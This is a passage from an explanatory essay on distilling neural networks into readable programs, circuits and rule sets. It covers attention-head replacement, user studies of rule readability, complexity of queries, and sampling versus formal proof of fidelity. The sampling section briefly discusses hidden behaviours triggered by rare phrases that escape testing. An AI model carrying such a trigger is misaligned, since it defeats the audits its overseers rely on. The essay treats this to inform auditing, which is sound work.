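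Skip-gram rules also miss the effect of distractors. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from others. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", which suggests that it marks the end of web addresses. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding distracting words to the start of texts, and each extra copy weakened the feature further. Their figures for how many features have distractors range from over a quarter to a majority. People who study only the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably overlook these exceptions.

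### Replacing parts of a working model

A stricter test is to put the readable part into the model and measure how much worse the model becomes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this with attention heads. They showed a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head attends and asked for a Python function that predicts the same pattern from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

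Each program was scored by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, while the program gives everything to the first, the score is $0.8/(1+0.2)$, or 67%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

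For nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the best programs were simple, and a large share mostly pointed to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best-fitting ones, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% at best, on the same kind of children's stories they had used to write the programs.

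This is less impressive when compared with deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did as little harm as replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, programs did better than deletion at every level tested. On multiple-choice questions, the models kept their accuracy with 30% to 40% of heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy, up to about half of them in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so much of the result concerns heads that matter little for these questions.

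The programs also replace only part of each attention head. They select which tokens the head attends to, but the original weights still determine what information moves from those tokens. The rest of the network stays in place, along with any facts stored in it.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, replaced feed-forward layers in the 28-layer language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then searched for a formula for each output number. They started with the layers that mattered least. Replacing one layer raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by up to 3 points, which they equate to about 10% more prediction error, and made the model 9.8% faster.

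Most of the loss came from the compression. When Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original layers in between, perplexity rose by nearly as much at most levels. They were aiming for speed. The formulas are hard to interpret because each of the 32 variables is a weighted mixture of the whole input vector.

Neither experiment tests Boix-Adserà's idea of replacing the upper layers, because in both the researchers chose parts that were easy to replace. The evidence on whether upper layers are easier to replace is mixed. In GPT-2 small, Hayes and colleagues found that programs matched attention patterns better in later layers, while Friedman and colleagues found that their rules fitted worse there. Predicting a head's attention pattern may be easier than predicting which features it produces. Li and colleagues converted the top blocks of DistilGPT2 into logic, but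 only for sorting tweets by emotion.

### One behaviour or the whole model

A single behaviour of a very large model can have a short description. Tan and colleagues asked a Llama model with a billion parameters to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula they selected is the true product plus a correction. For 234 × 567, it gives about 132,659, while the true product is 132,678.

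This formula may usefully summarise the model's errors, but its correction includes the sine of one of the numbers, which probably fits scattered mistakes rather than reflecting a step in the network's computation. The formula also covers only multiplication, which follows a rule and so requires none of the facts the model could store (up to 2 billion bits, at 2 bits per parameter).

SymTorch can narrow the range of inputs further by fitting a formula to a network's answers around a single input. On eight tabular datasets, these local formulas matched the network more closely than the linear approximations analysts commonly use. A formula fitted around one loan application can be accurate for similar applications but wrong for most others.

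Combining many narrow descriptions would not produce a small replacement for the model. The student would have to choose which description applies to each prompt, and in Nguyen's experiment that choice still depended on the transformer. A collection that also covered every fact the model can recall would have to be at least as long as the incompressible part of those facts.

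## Whether people can read and check the result

The number of gates or lines in a student shows how long it takes to read, but not what a person can do with it afterwards. Someone may want to work out the student's output for a given input by hand, learn what each gate or rule stands for, or answer a question such as whether the student ever refuses an applicant with no debts. The same student can make one of these tasks easy and another almost impossible. For example, if a tree has 1,024 leaves, all at depth 10, a person can find its output for any one applicant with only ten tests, but hardly anyone could describe how it treats applicants in general.

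The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls the ability to work out a model's answers by hand "simulatability". Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that Lipton distinguishes the effort of computing a single answer from that of reading the whole model. Computing one answer with this tree takes 10 tests, while reading all of it means going through 1,023. A small network can therefore be easier to read through than a deep tree, even if each of its answers takes more arithmetic.

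### What slows readers down

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, asked 51 non-experts to evaluate credit applications using decision tables, binary trees or written rules. Tables performed best on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence. In 1992, Subramanian and colleagues found trees better than tables. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, point out that the 1992 study used experts and measured only accuracy, so the two results may not conflict.

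In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features make a set of rules hard to use. Participants read rules about what an alien would eat, or which medicine it needed, under given conditions. Using aliens kept participants from relying on what they already knew. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed results from the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any question.

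| Change to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately, under names, instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 to 13 seconds |

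The result in the last row surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to help. It counts against circuits and programs, whose main advantage over trees is that they compute an intermediate result once and reuse it. But each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and every question required all of them, so the names saved little reading. Learning a function that a program calls ten times might well save more effort than it takes. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of logic programs by Schmid and colleagues, in which people sometimes worked through the programs faster when they recognised the intermediate concepts.

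None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer, when they had to say whether changing one input would change the result than when they only had to predict an answer. Auditors often need to ask the first kind of question.

Booth and colleagues tested forms closer to circuits, writing the same decision rules in eight logical forms, including DNF formulas, ANDs of ORs and decision diagrams. They showed the rules to people as indented lists in English. Each participant answered 60 questions, such as whether a car would speed up in a given situation. Some of the rules described faulty behaviour, so participants could not answer by common sense alone. How well people understood a formula depended on its length, its subject matter and negated connectives such as "not both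 of". DNF formulas, which many researchers assume are readable, were not significantly easier to understand than the other forms. The team had planned to test two more forms, but these produced formulas so long that people in the pilot studies refused to engage with them.

The type of gate also seems to affect readability. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri, 2022) compared DNF formulas with threshold expressions (a simple one is "at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$"). People were generally faster with the threshold expressions, and those less familiar with logic also found them easier to understand. Threshold expressions can be much shorter than equivalent DNF formulas, which may help explain these results.

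Participants in these studies were given neither Python code recovered from a network nor a circuit with shared gates. An indented list has to repeat a gate that feeds several others. The results therefore suggest what might make such circuits and programs hard to read, but they don't measure how well people read them.

### Judging every case at once

Predicting one answer is much easier than judging whether a model is safe on all inputs. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on the harder task using signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at some time, or at all times, within an interval. They showed 62 participants a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for an agent's movements, then asked whether the agent would win on every path that obeyed the rules.

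Suppose the rules require the agent to reach the flag by step 30 and to stay at least two squares from every opponent until step 20. Many paths that obey these rules win. But an agent can obey them and still run into an opponent at step 25, on its way to the flag, so the rules do not guarantee safety.

Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no path could satisfy them, or that they allowed a loss. On average they got 45% right, while guessing at random would give 33%. The rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues presented them as formulas, English text or decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text.

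People usually recognized valid rules, but they also usually judged rules that allowed a loss to be valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning path. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores.

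*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples would improve the results. The 55 participants had only two answers to choose from, valid or invalid. One group had to draw paths that obeyed the rules before answering, another did the same while software checked the paths, and a control group simply answered. The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62%, all above the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, and 34% of the paths drawn without feedback broke the rules.

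One of Hurley's participants imagined that the agent was trying to get caught, which is a sensible strategy because a single losing path proves that the rules are unsafe. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding exceptions, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than specialists in logic.

The scores don't transfer directly to circuits, because a circuit gives one answer for each input, whereas these rules permit many paths. But an auditor who asks whether a circuit ever refuses an applicant with no debts also has to reason about every case, and an auditor who tends to approve what they read may miss such a refusal. Researchers rarely check for this tendency. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

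### Policies written as programs

Some of the most direct work on distilling networks into programs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It learns a policy, a function from the current state to an action. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved like it. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to new tracks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree-shaped programs that match the networks they were distilled from and that people can explain and edit.

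Kohler and colleagues compared such students on a much larger scale. They distilled expert networks into about 40,000 policies, most for simple control tasks and the rest for simulated robots and Atari games. The students were linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small networks.

If a student policy learns to copy the expert only in states the expert visits, one small mistake can take it into a state it has never seen, where it makes worse mistakes. Distilling a classifier doesn't have this problem. The DAgger method addresses it by letting the student act and training it on the action the expert would have taken in each state the student reaches. In these experiments, DAgger worked better than copying the expert's own games.

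To compare different kinds of student, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation written out in sequence. They measured how long the code took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the time a person would need to work out an answer by hand, and how many bytes it occupied, as a stand-in for how much a person would have to read. Trees were faster than networks, but networks could be smaller. No kind of student was best on every task, since a small network gave the best balance of reward and readability for landing a spacecraft and a tree did so for Pong. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in each state, none of the students reached the target score.

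No people took part in the experiment. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures are sound because they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to follow than formulas. But writing out every operation removes the loops and reusable functions that make a program shorter than a circuit. A byte count also penalises good names, since `vertical_speed` takes up more space than `s[1]` even though a person would rather read it. The measures are therefore better suited to comparing trees with small networks than to judging the kind of code MIPS produces.

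### What the symbols stand for

A rule for recognising handwritten digits might be "pixel 212 is dark AND pixel 240 is light". Anyone can apply it, but they can't tell from it which feature of a digit it detects. The rule "has a closed loop AND has no vertical stroke" is just as short and much more informative. So a student's logic is readable only if its inputs already mean something, as blood tests and bank records do, or if another model first turns raw data into meaningful concepts.

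Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, take the second approach. Their network takes concepts that people understand as inputs and learns a weight for each one that reflects how much it relies on that concept. Training penalises the entropy of these weights, which is high when they are evenly spread and low when a few dominate. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have only about 0.24. The penalty pushes the network to use few concepts, so the truth table over them stays small enough to turn into a short formula. The method can produce a formula for a single prediction or for a whole class. Barbiero and colleagues describe the network as explainable by design because the constraint applies during training.

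A formula can mislead its reader if the names in it are inaccurate. If a second network detects the concepts in raw data, each detector can respond to something other than what its name suggests, as with the dog breed that one rule described as "nose and ears and legs". If a rule combines three concepts and each detector matches its name on 95% of inputs, then on up to 15% of inputs the rule as a person reads it may give a different answer from the rule the computer runs. The formula could still have perfect fidelity to the network, since both would use the same faulty detectors.

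The mismatch may also be systematic. A detector labelled "stable job" might respond mainly to the applicant's postcode, and an auditor who read the rule "stable job AND low debt" would not see that it depends on where people live. To catch this, someone has to test the detector separately, for instance by changing the postcode but not the employment record.

Good names can mislead even when they are correct. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, the participants tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. A reader who sees "has an @ sign" in an email rule might likewise assume the rest of the rule is sensible.

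### Questions a computer can answer

Software can answer some questions about the student without a person having to read it, and how fast depends on the student's form. For example, software can check whether a decision tree ever refuses anyone by searching for a leaf labeled "refuse". If no path tests the same variable twice, each leaf has at least one input that reaches it, so finding such a leaf shows that the tree refuses some input.

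For a circuit, a similar inspection can fail. Take this AND of four parts:

($a$ OR $b$) AND ($a$ OR NOT $b$) AND (NOT $a$ OR $b$) AND (NOT $a$ OR NOT $b$).

Each part equals 1 on three of the four possible inputs, but each input makes a different part 0, so the whole formula always equals 0. Deciding whether a formula can ever equal 1 is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-complete. General circuits include all such formulas, so deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is also NP-hard.

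Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this kind of difference to compare classes of models. For a given question, they call one class more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. Decision trees are a special case of their decision diagrams, which let branches merge but never test a variable twice on one path.

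| Question about a model with 0/1 inputs | Decision diagram | One threshold gate | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to get a different answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular input values guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest number of input values that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
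| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give the answer 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP contains problems such as proving that a formula is never true, and #P contains counting problems at least as hard as anything in NP. All four questions are as hard for general circuits as for networks, because converting either into the other increases its size only polynomially.

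For example, a computer can use the 20-test diagram for the bank's rule about ten pairs of warning signs to quickly find the smallest change to an applicant's record that would alter the decision. It gives each branch a length of 0 if the branch agrees with the record and 1 if it doesn't, then finds the shortest path to a leaf with the other answer. An applicant who shows both signs in three pairs has to change at least three entries to get the loan. The method works because every path in the diagram corresponds to a real input. If a path could test a variable twice, the shortest path might require the same variable to be both 0 and 1.

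Counting approvals is just as simple. For random applicants, each pair passes with probability 3/4, so the diagram approves $(3/4)^{10}$, or 5.6%, of them. If an applicant shows the first sign in the first pair, that pair passes with probability 1/2, and the chance of approval drops to $\frac12 \cdot (3/4)^9$, or 3.8%. A computer calculates these numbers by working backwards through the 20 tests.

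*Interpretable DNFs* (2025) applies a related standard to rules, treating a formula as readable only if both its positive and its negative decisions have short explanations. The bank can explain a refusal by naming two signs, but to explain an approval it has to name one absent sign in each of the ten pairs. A depth-$k$ tree always meets the standard, because the path to any leaf gives a reason with at most $k$ conditions.

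Barceló and colleagues' measure describes how the work of answering the four questions grows with a model's size. For a circuit with 20 inputs, a computer can answer all four for any applicant by trying about a million cases. The measure doesn't cover whether a person could follow the model, and they don't claim that it is the right definition of readability.

### Samples and proofs

Reading a student can reveal whether its rules make sense, but checking that it matches the teacher requires running or analysing both. The simplest check is to compare their answers on random inputs. The argument that gave 300 agreeing samples for a fidelity of 99% requires $0.999^n \leq 0.05$ for a fidelity of 99.9%, or

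$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 agreeing samples show with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below 0.1%. An auditor who is willing to accept one disagreement among the samples needs about 4,740.

The samples have to be new, and testing more students requires more samples for each, because any of them could pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 students on separate samples, and each disagrees with the teacher slightly more than 0.1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Raising the number of samples to about 6,000 for each student brings that chance back down to 5%.

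A test of this size usually misses rare inputs. If the teacher has a hidden behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that 2,995 samples contain no example of it. A 95% chance of finding at least one example requires about 300,000 samples. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that never occurs in normal use, no number of normal inputs will reveal it.

The guarantee can also stop holding when the inputs change. Suppose self-employed applicants make up 0.01% of this year's applications, and the student disagrees with the teacher on all of those applications and no others. The student meets the standard and has about a 74% chance of passing the test with 2,995 samples. If the bank then advertises to the self-employed and their share rises to 5%, the student will disagree with the teacher on 5% of applications. In general, if no input becomes more than $c$ times as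 common as before, the rate of disagreement can grow by at most a factor of $c$.

A proof that two models agree covers every input in a stated set, including rare ones. With 20 Boolean inputs, an engineer can simply try every case. For larger sets, the engineer can connect both models to the same inputs, join their outputs with an XOR gate, and give the combined circuit to a solver. The checks on small circuits from transformers used a similar method. The models agree on the whole set exactly when the combined circuit can never output 1.

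This is the satisfiability problem again, so the solving time can grow exponentially. Kohler and colleagues tried a simpler task, proving that their student networks never choose certain actions in certain states. The time rose steeply with network size, even though these networks were tiny. Proofs about a large teacher are probably infeasible unless its structure happens to help the solver.

Proving something about the student alone is often easier, for example that it never fires the engine that pushes a spacecraft down when it is near the ground. If the student and teacher also agree on 2,995 sampled inputs, we can be 95% confident that the teacher does this on less than 0.1% of inputs of the same kind. This doesn't show that the teacher never does it.

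A solver can prove that a student satisfies a formal rule, but a person still has to choose the rule and judge whether it excludes everything dangerous. Siu and colleagues' participants were bad at that judgement. Kohler and colleagues call it an open problem to design questions that cover all the risks, and they generated theirs at random.

### Explaining the teacher or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to the whole practice of explaining a network after training. Rudin argued that if a readable model matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If the match is imperfect, the model misreports some of the network's decisions, and a reader may not know which ones. With 90% fidelity, it misreports one decision in ten.

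A simple model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, and the model used race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and the score may depend on age in a way that the simple model could not express. The simple model's use of race therefore didn't show that COMPAS used it. Even a simple model that always matched the original could compute its answers differently.

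Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start. For instance, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Kohler and colleagues reply that nobody established whether people could read those trees, whose tests use weighted sums.

The objection is weaker when the student replaces the teacher. If the bank retires its network and uses the 19-gate circuit to make decisions, the circuit contains the actual reason for every refusal, even where it disagrees with the old network. The bank should then choose the student for its accuracy, fairness and ease of checking, and can treat the network as a source of training labels. Used this way, distillation is one way of doing what Rudin recommends, and whether the teacher helps is a practical question. The teacher raised the accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's tree by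 about two percentage points, but it helped Suh and Jha's circuits much less consistently.

A student can replace its teacher only if it does the job well enough. The better logic circuit from DistilGPT2 was about eight points less accurate than its teacher, and a company might not accept that loss. If the company keeps the network, Rudin's objection applies in full. It also applies to decisions the network has already made. The new circuit can be used to explain why the bank's network refused someone last year only if the network worked the same way.
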